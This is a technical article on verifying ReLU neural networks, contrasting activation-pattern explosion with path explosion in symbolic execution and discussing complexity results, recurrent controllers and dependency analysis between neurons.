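# How the explosion of activation patterns in ReLU networks differs from path explosion in programs

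## Program paths and activation patterns: how a network becomes a program

Symbolic execution analyzes a program by running it on unknowns instead of concrete inputs and following each branch that some input could take. Programmers use it to find inputs that crash a program or get past a security check, and sometimes to prove that no such input exists. Its main obstacle is path explosion. The number of paths through a program can double with every branch, and loops can make it infinite. Researchers have developed many heuristics for coping with this.

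ReLU networks, one of the most common kinds of neural network, present a similar difficulty. On any given input, each neuron is in one of two states, so the number of conceivable combinations doubles with every neuron. A proof about the network has to cover every combination that can occur. One can rewrite the network as an ordinary program with one if-statement per neuron, so that each combination of states becomes a path through the program. The heuristics used for programs may therefore seem to apply to networks too.

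### Symbolic execution on two if-statements

Take a small program with two numerical inputs, u and v:

```
r = 0
if u > 0:  r = r + u
if v > u:  r = r + v
return r
```

Suppose we want to check that r is never negative. Ordinary testing tries pairs of numbers one at a time. Symbolic execution leaves u and v as symbols and begins with no assumptions about them. At the first if-statement both outcomes are possible, so the execution forks into two copies. In one, u > 0 and r = u; in the other, u ≤ 0 and r = 0. Each copy forks again at the second if-statement, which gives four results.

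| First test | Second test | Path condition | Value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | u > 0 and v > u | u + v |
| true | false | u > 0 and v ≤ u | u |
| false | true | u ≤ 0 and v > u | v |
| false | false | u ≤ 0 and v ≤ u | 0 |

Each row describes a path, which is one complete sequence of branch decisions through the program. The path condition is the conjunction of constraints on the input that makes the program follow that path. To check the author's requirement, the tool adds the constraint r < 0 to each path condition and passes the result to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or reports that there are none. Only the row with u ≤ 0 and v > u has a solution. For example, the program returns −1 when u = −2 and v = −1. The analysis has found a bug and an input that reproduces it, and has shown that the other three paths do not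 have this bug.

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) introduced the term "path condition" and gave the rule for forking. When execution reaches a test, the tool checks whether the current path condition implies that the test is true or that it is false. If it implies either, execution continues on that side alone; if both outcomes remain possible, execution forks. As a result, every completed path is feasible, meaning that at least one concrete input follows it. No input satisfies the path conditions of two different paths, so the paths divide the inputs without overlap. The rule depends on a solver that can settle the implications, and King warned that no mechanical procedure can always do so, even for modest programming languages.

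Adding a third independent if-statement to the program would give eight paths, and thirty would give more than a billion. Each path also takes up memory. KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, keeps a separate state for every path it is exploring, and according to *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that state holds the current instruction, the stack, the address space and all constraints collected so far. Loops add more paths, since each further iteration counts as a new one. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) names loops and function calls as the main sources of path explosion. It gives the example of a loop that reads a new unknown value on each iteration and continues while that value is positive, which produces infinitely many paths.

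### ReLU networks and the verification question

The simplest neural networks are sequences of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is called the pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to it, here the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which are then fixed before verification begins.

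A ReLU neuron's phase is active if its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern assigns a phase to every ReLU neuron in the network. When the pattern is fixed, each active ReLU passes its input through unchanged and each inactive one outputs zero, so the network computes an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The inputs that produce a given pattern form its activation region, which is convex because linear inequalities define it.

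Papers differ on how to classify a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) both count such a neuron as both active and inactive. The neuron outputs zero either way, so the choice does not affect the network's function. Counting zero as only inactive gives every input exactly one activation pattern, just as a deterministic program takes one branch at each if-statement and so follows exactly one path for each input.

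People usually want to know whether a trained network's output satisfies a certain property for every allowed input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes this as ∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)), where f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is the property. It notes that in practice verifiers search for a counterexample, an allowed input whose output violates ψ. If the search shows that there is none, the property holds. The most widely studied case is local robustness, which requires that the network assign the same class to a correctly classified image after any change to it up to a size ε.

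The annual competition for network verification tools follows the same scheme. Each problem file describes what a counterexample would look like, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Software verification also has this form. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) states the network question in programmers' terms, as a precondition on the input that must imply a postcondition on the output. It adds that a software verifier has to reason about the finite-precision numbers a computer actually uses. In the program above, the requirement that r never be negative is such a postcondition.

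### From neuron to if-statement

Code that runs a neural network normally has no branches that depend on the input. It multiplies matrices and applies the same function to every entry of the result, which is part of why it runs so fast on graphics processors. To make symbolic execution applicable, someone has to put the branches in. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, did this in an early tool called DeepCheck, which translates each neuron into a piece of code along these lines:

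```
val = 0
for each neuron j in the previous layer:
    val = val + weight[j] * output[j]
val = val + bias
if val > 0:  result = val
else:        result = 0
```

The loop causes no forking, since the size of the previous layer fixes the number of iterations before the program starts. Only the if-statement can take different branches for different inputs, and its two branches correspond to the neuron's two phases.

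DeepCheck avoided exploring all paths by running the translated program on one concrete image of a handwritten digit. It recorded which way each if-statement went, then turned a single pixel into an unknown, so the path condition became a list of linear inequalities in that unknown. The tool added the allowed range of pixel values and the requirement that some wrong label score highest, and passed everything to the solver Z3. A solution is a new value for the pixel that leaves the activation pattern unchanged but makes the network misclassify the digit. Each of the ten test images had between 1 and 47 such pixels out of 784. These results are sound as attacks but would cover very little as verification, because each query covers one activation pattern and lets one pixel vary.

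Usman, Noller and colleagues later built *NEUROSPF*, a tool that translates networks into Java so that an existing symbolic execution tool can analyse them. With one pixel unknown, it took 54 seconds to find a change that made the network classify an 8 as a 9. The translation is easy but does not reduce the path explosion, and they warn that running the tool with every input unknown "will likely not scale".

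Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, translate whole networks into programs that contain only assignments of affine functions and if-statements that test an affine function against zero. They also compare two ways of writing a layer of n neurons. A single case distinction over the whole layer needs 2ⁿ branches, whereas handling the neurons one after another needs only n if-statements. The second program is exponentially shorter, but both have 2ⁿ paths.

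Along any one path, if the first layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the second applies W₂ and b₂ to that, the result is (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again given by a matrix and a vector. An inactive neuron sets its row to zero before the next multiplication. The tool can therefore store the entire symbolic state of a path as one matrix and one vector, however deep the network. King's programs could multiply two unknowns together, so their variables held polynomials and their tests compared polynomials with zero. In a network program, every test is linear in the input, and solvers can always decide linear constraints over real numbers.

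The translation gives a dictionary between the two fields:

| In the program | In the network |
|---|---|
| if-statement (branch) | ReLU neuron |
| side taken at the branch | phase of the neuron |
| path | activation pattern |
| path prefix (the first part of a path, up to some branch) | phases of the neurons computed so far |
| path condition | linear inequalities on the input, one per neuron |
| set of inputs that follow the path | activation region |
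| feasible path | feasible pattern, one that some allowed input produces |
| assertion on the result | property of the output |

Böing, Howar and colleagues use the correspondence this way in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, where "paths of a network" means paths of the program they translated the network into. "Path" also commonly means a chain of edges from an input to an output through the network's graph. Such a chain visits only one neuron per layer, whereas an activation pattern includes every neuron.

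A neuron in the first layer always contributes the same inequality or its negation, but the inequality for a later neuron depends on the phases of neurons in earlier layers, since they determine which affine function of the input reaches it. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) calls the tests "history-dependent" for this reason. This dependence can occur in a network of only three neurons.

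### A network with three neurons

The following network serves as the running example. It has one input x, which lies between −1 and 3, and computes

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(x − 1)
- c = ReLU(a − 2b − 0.5)

The neurons a and b form the first layer, c forms the second, and the output is c. As a program it has three if-statements:

```
if x > 0:                a = x
else:                    a = 0
if x - 1 > 0:            b = x - 1
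else:                    b = 0
if a - 2*b - 0.5 > 0:    c = a - 2*b - 0.5
else:                    c = 0
return c
```

The first two if-statements can go in either order, because neither neuron uses the other's result, but the third must come last. We write a pattern as the phases of a, b and c, in that order. The three branches give eight candidate patterns, some of which may be infeasible.

On the input x = 0.8, the program sets a = 0.8 and b = 0, and the last test compares 0.3 with zero, so the pattern is (active, inactive, active) and the output is 0.3. We get the path condition by keeping x as an unknown and making the same decisions. The first two give x > 0 and x − 1 ≤ 0. At the third, a = x and b = 0, so the test is x − 0.5 > 0. Within the allowed range of x, the path condition reduces to 0.5 < x ≤ 1, and on that interval the network computes x − 0.5.

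Suppose one decision changes, so that b is active as well. The code of the third if-statement is the same as before, but b now stands for x − 1, so a − 2b − 0.5 becomes x − 2(x − 1) − 0.5, or 1.5 − x. The test for c is now 1.5 − x > 0, so c is active for small enough x rather than for large enough x, as it was when b was inactive.

We might want to verify that c ≤ 1 in this network for every x from −1 to 3, or find a counterexample. Testing x = 0.8 gives c = 0.3 and testing x = 2 gives c = 0, but no finite number of such tests can prove the bound for the whole interval. Checking every feasible activation pattern would either prove it or find a counterexample, and this is quick for three neurons.

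### Whether a phase has to be a branch

The translator adds the if-statements to the program, though the network's definition does not require them. Manino and colleagues write the ReLU both as a case distinction and as max(0, x), and a C programmer can compute the maximum with the standard library function `fmaxf`. If an analysis treats the maximum as a basic operation, the running example has a single path. Its path condition is −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, and its result is max(0, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − 0.5).

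This technique is well known in program analysis. Baldoni and colleagues describe tools that merge the two sides of an if-statement into one state, whose variables hold expressions of the form "if the condition holds then this value, else that one". A compiler can have the same effect by emitting a conditional-select instruction instead of a jump, so the same source code may or may not fork depending on how it is compiled. Baldoni and colleagues cite a comparison of two implementations of the same program in which such instructions reduced the number of paths exponentially.

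The resulting formula is harder for the solver. A ReLU with input s and output z is encoded as "s ≤ 0 and z = 0, or s ≥ 0 and z = s", and a formula with one such "or" per neuron contains all the old cases in compressed form. A good solver may not need to check each case separately, but in the worst case it still has exponentially many to check, since verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete for the usual properties, as Manino and colleagues point out.

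So the number of paths depends on how the program is written and which operations the tool treats as branches, but the number of feasible activation patterns depends only on the weights and the allowed inputs. An analysis doesn't have to treat phases as paths, and the strongest network verifiers mostly delay doing so. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes output bounds that hold for a whole set of inputs, and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds.

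Each heuristic against path explosion works because ordinary programs tend to have a particular property. Reusing a function's summary helps when a program calls the function again under conditions the summary covers, and checking path prefixes for contradictions helps when early decisions often rule out later ones. Anyone who wants to apply such a technique to a ReLU network, or to assess a paper that has done so, needs to identify the property and then find out whether the network has it too. The dictionary above helps with the first step by giving the network counterpart of a branch or a prefix. Whether the network has the property depends on its structure and often on its trained weights.

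## Counting the paths when there are no loops

The loop on positive inputs that Baldoni and colleagues use as an example looks roughly like this:

```
x = read_input()
while x > 0:
    x = read_input()
```

Every call to `read_input` returns a new unknown. If we call these unknowns α₁, α₂ and so on, a run that goes round the loop k times has the path condition

α₁ > 0, …, αₖ > 0, αₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.

Every k gives one such path, and the program takes each path on some input, so a single branch in the code produces infinitely many feasible paths. They also differ in length, since the path with k iterations contains k + 1 decisions.

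In a feedforward ReLU network, values only pass forward from layer to layer, so the program that computes it executes each ReLU's if-statement exactly once. With N ReLU neurons, every path contains N decisions, and there are at most 2ᴺ paths.

In practice, the finite number can be much harder to handle. The reading loop has only 101 paths if it runs at most 100 times. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, candidate patterns. Often only a tiny fraction of these are feasible, but a tool that tried every combination could not finish in practice. The finite bound still matters because it determines which questions an algorithm can settle at all, and it makes several well-known heuristics irrelevant.

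### Loops with constant bounds

A neuron's summation loop doesn't fork, because its bound is a constant. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, these loops perform 79,400 multiplications each time the network runs, but only the 100 ReLU tests can cause a fork.

The same is true of loops over the neurons in a layer and over the layers, because the architecture fixes their bounds before the network receives any input. Writing out every sum term by term would remove the loops without changing the set of paths.

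### What a finite count makes possible

Because every path ends after N decisions, a search that tries both phases of every neuron always terminates. Katz and colleagues use this to prove that their solver, Reluplex, can settle every query. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It normally splits on a neuron only when it has to, but for the proof, they consider a strategy that splits on all of them first. Each resulting subproblem contains only linear constraints, which simplex can solve in finitely many steps. The search therefore finishes and covers every path without a depth limit. In a looping program, such a limit makes the search stop but leaves all longer paths unchecked.

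Checking the property for a single activation pattern means solving a linear program, which is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve such problems in time polynomial in their size. In the running example, the pattern (active, inactive, active) has the path condition 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, with the boundaries included, and its output is x − 0.5. The largest output is 0.5, at x = 1, so this pattern contains no counterexample to the property c ≤ 1. The other patterns require seven more linear programs. Some of these have no solution, and none gives an output above 0.5, so the property holds.

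In general, the linear program has one unknown per network input and one inequality per ReLU, plus the inequalities for the allowed inputs and the property. For one of the collision avoidance networks, it has five unknowns and 300 ReLU inequalities. Some properties need more than one linear program per pattern. Checking robustness among ten classes, for instance, takes a separate linear program for each of the nine wrong classes, to determine whether that class can score highest.

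All this assumes real arithmetic. As Manino and colleagues explain, computers round after each operation, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. The computed function is therefore not exactly affine on an activation region, and a property proved with linear programs may fail in the deployed code.

Because one pattern can be checked quickly, the whole problem is also in the complexity class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that an activation pattern can serve as the evidence. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the counterexample itself, but had not shown that there is always one with coordinates short enough to write down. The linear program avoids this problem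 because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial size.

The question is also NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. A single ReLU can compute a logical "or". If the inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Further ReLUs keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in this construction too, and found that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed constant, because the number of linear programs is then bounded.

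Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete. Manino and colleagues point out that verification is undecidable for programs in general, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Sälzer and Lange describe the difference in terms of length and width. The difficulty with a program is how long a run may need to be before it reaches a given state, whereas a network's length is fixed by its number of layers and the difficulty comes from its width, the continuous range of values each layer can take.

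### Heuristics that need a loop

Many symbolic execution tools follow each loop only up to a chosen number of iterations. This keeps the search finite, but Baldoni and colleagues warn that it can easily miss interesting paths. In neural network code, the bound has no effect once it reaches the size of the largest layer. If the bound is lower, a tool that discards executions exceeding it may discard all of them, because every input runs a summation loop the same number of times. The tool will then report that the property being checked holds, since no execution remains that could violate it.

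A loop summary describes the combined effect of any number of iterations, so the tool doesn't have to follow each possible number of iterations separately. *Looping Structures in Symbolic Execution* (Verboom, 2023) gives a small program for which this would help. The program reads a string and adds one to a counter for every letter i. It crashes if it reads a p after the counter has reached a set limit, and any character other than i or p ends it normally. An input of n characters allows up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 paths. (Verboom gives 3ⁿ, which does not account for the early exit.) The running times of KLEE and another tool, JDart, grew exponentially with the limit. But once a tool has derived that each i adds one, it can construct a crashing input directly, by writing as many i's as the limit requires and then a p.

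Summarizing a neuron's summation loop cannot remove any paths, though it might save some computing time. Iteration j adds `weight[j] * output[j]`, which is a different amount each time. The number of iterations is known, so ordinary symbolic execution already produces the complete weighted sum on a single path.

Loop invariants and k-induction both cover infinitely many iterations with a finite proof. An invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that each iteration preserves. A k-induction proof shows that a property holds for the first k iterations, and that whenever it holds for k iterations in a row, it also holds for the next. A feedforward network has only finitely many steps. Its layers also differ from loop iterations in that each has its own weights, so proving that one layer preserves a statement does not prove that the next one does. Network verifiers often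 work through the layers in order, calculating new bounds for each one.

Loops also affect the order of the search. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before trying another, so it can stay in a loop indefinitely. According to Baldoni and colleagues, KLEE can choose paths with probabilities that depend partly on their length, which keeps the search from getting stuck in loops. Other tools first explore the state closest to a target instruction. In a network program, all complete paths have the same length, and all states that have reached the same neuron are equally far from the final assertion, so neither length nor distance can be used to rank them.

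Preferring short path prefixes can make matters worse because it amounts to breadth-first search, which may hold 2ᵏ states in memory after k neurons without completing a single path. Depth-first search reaches an output after N decisions and has at most N alternatives waiting. The order of search matters more in a branch-and-bound tree, where depth varies because the tool need not split on every neuron.

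If loop heuristics have been carried over by mistake, the breakdown of the tool's running time often shows it. In the 784-input network above, loop tests outnumber ReLU tests by almost 800 to one, so even a little time spent on each loop test can dominate the total. Warning signs include solver calls at the loop tests, verdicts that change with the unrolling bound, and a paper that lists this bound among its tuned parameters. A simple check is that the number of forks along one path should never exceed the number of ReLUs.

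### Recurrent networks and controllers

Iteration returns when a network runs repeatedly and each run depends on the previous one. A recurrent network reads a sequence and carries a hidden state h from one element to the next, for example by computing hₜ = ReLU(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b). A controller acts on its environment, observes the result and acts again.

For a fixed number of steps T, one can unroll such a system into a feedforward network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes this for recurrent networks, where each time step becomes a layer and all these layers share the same weights. With N ReLUs per step, every path has NT decisions, so there are at most 2ᴺᵀ patterns. If T has no limit, there are infinitely many patterns of different lengths, as in the loop that reads positive inputs.

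Verification then becomes undecidable again. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this for ReLU controllers, even when the environment only feeds the controller's output back as its next input. The network in the proof has three inputs, which hold a line number and two counters. Each run of the network performs one step of a simple program that can increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a program ever reaches its last line, so none can decide whether the control system reaches the corresponding state. The problem is undecidable even for networks with six hidden layers and a single starting state.

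Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied how hard it is to decide whether repeatedly applying a network with only four neurons per layer can lead from a given set of inputs into a target set. The difficulty depends on how the number of steps is limited. If the maximum number of steps T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete. In binary, T takes only about log₂ T digits, so a short problem statement can allow an enormous number of steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains problems outside NP. Without a maximum, the problem is undecidable. Narrow layers therefore do not make the worst case tractable.

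Here the loop techniques become useful again. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, apply three of them to recurrent controllers:

- Unrolling settles properties that have a time limit.
- Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. Such a run can repeat forever, which disproves the claim that the system always reaches the goal eventually.
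- An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all starting states and that no step leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever.

One of their examples shows what an invariant can add. A small recurrent network starts with z = 0 and updates it by

zₜ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If a tool calculates bounds for each term separately, it finds that z is at most 1 after one step, at most 2 after two and at most 3 after three. In fact, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) never exceeds ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so z stays at 0. The statement z = 0 is an invariant, and it settles the question for any number of steps.

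Hosseini and colleagues also tested controllers that balance a pole on a cart, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, they proved that the pole stays balanced forever at each of four angle limits, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. For a controller with a single layer of 32 neurons, two of the four queries reached the 10,000-second time limit.

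Unrolling also takes much longer as the number of steps grows. The next table gives the time in seconds to check whether a simulated moon lander's tilt is below 6 degrees after a given number of steps. The first method unrolls the controller into a feedforward network. The second encodes the recurrence directly as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Here, those unknowns represent the phases. The third starts by calculating bounds to fix as many phases as possible.

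| Steps | Feedforward unrolling | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Invariants avoid this growth, but precise ones are hard to compute for nonlinear networks, and the results are often too conservative, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some recent methods therefore keep a fixed number of steps. For each step up to T, the method in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes a set containing every state the system could be in. It then checks whether any of these sets overlaps the unsafe region. Approximation errors can accumulate from step to step. To limit them, Lin and Hong (2026),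 in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split only at the time steps that contribute most to the property.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found invariants for some sequence models that are not ReLU networks, including Mamba, an architecture used for language models. These models' layers update each component of the state by the rule h ← ah + u, with a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and u lies between −1 and 1, the interval from −2 to 2 is an invariant, because halving any number in it and adding u gives another number in it. With such intervals, Xie and Alanwar can certify a model's answer when a passage repeats any number of times before the text in question, even if every copy contains different small changes, and the amount of computation does not grow with the number of copies.

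Whether such intervals exist depends on the update rule. In one of Xie and Alanwar's counterexamples, each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15 percent and adds a small input. The true state stays bounded, but the calculated bounds form an axis-aligned box, which has to grow to contain its own rotated copy. This growth outweighs the shrinking, so the box's width increases by a factor approaching 1.2 per step and the bounds eventually become useless.

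## How the phase of one neuron constrains the others

The figure of 2ᴺ counts every combination of phases, including those that no input produces. A network reaches it only if each neuron can take either phase regardless of the others' phases. Neurons usually can't, because they all compute their pre-activations from the same input.

### The patterns of the running example

The running example computes a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1) and c = ReLU(a − 2b − 0.5), with x between −1 and 3. The following patterns occur as x rises, written in the order a, b, c with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

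| Range of x | Pattern | Pre-activation of c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 000 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | 100 | x − 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | 101 | x − 0.5 | x − 0.5 |
| 1 < x < 1.5 | 111 | 1.5 − x | 1.5 − x |
| 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 110 | 1.5 − x | 0 |

Only five of the eight candidates are feasible. The pattern changes at x = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and exactly one neuron switches phase each time.

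Two implications account for the missing patterns. If b is active, then x > 1, so a is active too, which rules out 010 and 011. If c is active, then a must be active, because without a's contribution the pre-activation of c is at most −0.5. This rules out 001 and, again, 011. Equivalently, when a is inactive, b and c are both inactive. Neither b nor c constrains the other, since all four combinations of their phases occur.

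Symbolic execution finds these facts as it runs. Under King's forking rule, it reaches six tests in this program and forks at four of them, which gives five paths. The other two tests are on the side where a is inactive. There, the path condition x ≤ 0 contradicts x − 1 > 0, and the test for c compares −0.5 with zero. Each dependency between neurons appears as a test at which the execution does not fork.

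When b is inactive, c is active if x > 0.5. When b is active, c is active if x < 1.5. An analysis that has fixed c as active but has not fixed b therefore cannot yet express the condition for c as a single linear inequality.

### How a pattern determines each test

To write each pre-activation under a fixed pattern as an affine function of the input, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use one extra matrix per layer, which sets the rows of the inactive neurons to zero. The matrix D₁ has a 1 on its diagonal for each active neuron of the first layer, a 0 for each inactive one, and zeros everywhere else. The pre-activations of the first two layers are then

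z₁ = W₁x + b₁

z₂ = W₂D₁z₁ + b₂

and the third layer follows in the same way from W₃, D₂ and z₂.

For the running example, let s be 1 if a is active and 0 if not, and let t do the same for b. The pre-activation of c is

s·x − 2t(x − 1) − 0.5 = (s − 2t)x + 2t − 0.5.

Setting s = 1 and t = 0 gives x − 0.5, and setting both to 1 gives 1.5 − x. The formula also gives 1.5 − 2x for s = 0 and t = 1, although no input produces those phases. A path condition can therefore be written down even for an infeasible path. A path is feasible only if the inequalities of all the neurons have a common solution.

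A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible matrices D, so the test of a neuron in the next layer may be any of up to 2ⁿ different affine functions. How many of them matter depends on how many settings of the earlier layer are feasible. Stargalla and colleagues analyze a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each. Only seven of its 64 candidate patterns occur, two of them only on the line y = 0. So few occur because two first-layer neurons, with pre-activations y and −y, are never active together, and because two second-layer neurons copy the outputs of those neurons, so each copy always has the same phase as its original.

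Geometrically, the boundary between the phases of a first-layer neuron is a hyperplane, the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. It is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and a plane if it has three. For neurons in later layers, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe the boundaries as "bent hyperplanes". For example, a network with inputs x and y might have a first-layer neuron p = ReLU(x) and a second-layer neuron q = ReLU(p + y − 1). The boundary of q is the set where p + y = 1. To the left of x = 0, p outputs zero, so the boundary is the horizontal line y = 1. To the right, p outputs x, so the boundary is the sloping line y = 1 − x. It bends at x = 0 because p changes phase there.

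Hanin and Rolnick prove that this holds in general, apart from exceptional choices of weights. Inside each activation region of the earlier layers, a neuron's boundary is part of at most one hyperplane, so it can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. The pieces of a boundary need not connect. In the running example, c's boundary consists of the points 0.5 and 1.5, on either side of b's boundary at x = 1, and has no piece where a is inactive. The activation regions are the connected parts of the input space that remain when all the boundaries are removed.

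### Independent and correlated branches in programs

Some programs do reach the full count of paths. Shen, Shinde and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Execution*, use an example that goes through 4,096 entries of a file and counts the zeros:

```
for i from 0 to 4095:
    if file[i] == 0:  count = count + 1
```

Every test concerns a different unknown, so earlier outcomes never determine the next one. All 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ paths (about 10¹²³³) are feasible, so checking path prefixes for contradictions removes none. (Merging states works much better here because the code after the loop uses only the count, which has 4,097 possible values.) Every combination of phases can likewise occur in a network if each of 4,096 neurons receives its own input that can be positive or negative.

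Most programs are less extreme. Ding, Tan and Liu, in *A Survey of Infeasible Path Detection*, observe that a sizable number of a program's paths are generally infeasible, whatever the quality of the code. Young and Smith give an example from eqntott, a program in a 1992 benchmark suite:

```
if aa == 2:   aa = 0
if bb == 2:   bb = 0
if aa != bb:  ...
```

If the first two tests are true, both variables are 0 at the third test, so it must be false. The other seven paths are feasible. This program closely resembles the network because the path determines which values the third test compares. It compares 0 with bb if the first test was true, and the original aa with bb if it was false.

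Correlation of this kind is common in programs. According to the reading notes in *detecting infeasible paths statically* (2005), Bodik, Gupta and Soffa found in 1997 that 9 to 40 percent of the conditionals in large programs have an outcome that a compiler can determine from earlier statements or branches along at least one path. The difference between programs and networks is therefore one of degree. Branches in a program correlate mostly when they involve the same variables, and many pairs of branches share none. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, so all the tests in a layer involve the same inputs.

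Sharing inputs makes an implication between two neurons possible but does not guarantee one, and it also makes implications harder to find. A compiler can often recognize a correlation from the code alone, as in eqntott, but the code for two neurons looks the same whether or not one forces the other, because that depends only on the weights and the allowed inputs.

The eqntott example also shows that a constraint can involve three branches, where no single outcome forces another but two together can force a third. Three neurons with the pre-activations x, y and 1 − x − y are constrained in the same way. Any two of them can take all four combinations of phases, but the three cannot all be inactive, because x and y would both have to be at most 0 and add up to at least 1. A list of pairwise implications misses this constraint, though a learned conflict clause can express it.

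Young and Smith distinguish logical correlation, which always holds, from statistical correlation, which is likely but not guaranteed. Recording which neurons are active together on thousands of test images is easy, but it shows only statistical correlation. Two neurons that have the same phase on every test image may still differ on another allowed input, and that input could be the counterexample. A verifier can use these statistics to choose which combinations of phases to try first, but it may skip a combination only after proving it impossible.

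### Computing the dependencies

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presents Venus, a verifier that searches for pairwise implications and uses them to reduce the search. Venus starts with a lower and an upper bound on each pre-activation. A neuron whose bounds have the same sign is stable, meaning that its phase is the same for every input under consideration, and it needs no further work. Venus looks for implications among the remaining, unstable neurons. Each implication eliminates a quarter of the candidate patterns, although the eliminated sets can overlap, as they do at 011 in the running example.

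For two neurons in the same layer, the method computes which values one pre-activation can take when the other is zero. In the running example, the pre-activation of a is zero only at x = 0, where that of b is −1. The pre-activation of b is zero only at x = 1, where that of a is 1. From the signs of these two values, the method infers that b is inactive whenever a is inactive.

The argument also works with many inputs, provided the input set is convex. If some input made a inactive and b active, a straight line would connect it to an input where a's pre-activation is zero and b's is therefore negative. Somewhere along that line, b's pre-activation would be zero while a's was still negative, which contradicts the second finding. Other combinations of signs give the other three kinds of implication.

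Two first-layer neurons constrain each other when their boundaries do not cross within the allowed inputs. The boundaries then divide those inputs into three parts, so one of the four combinations of phases is missing. If the boundaries do cross there, all four combinations normally occur around the crossing. In a network with one input variable, boundaries are points and cannot cross, so any two unstable first-layer neurons with different boundaries constrain each other. With two or more input variables, boundaries are hyperplanes, and any two that are not parallel cross somewhere, so their neurons constrain each other only if the crossing lies outside the allowed inputs.

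Between one layer and the next, the method uses interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of a sum from the ranges of its terms. In the running example, a lies between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 2, so the pre-activation of c is at most 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If a is inactive, its contribution of up to 3 disappears and the upper bound falls to −0.5, so c must be inactive too. Similarly, a neuron must be active if removing a negative contribution raises its lower bound to zero or above.

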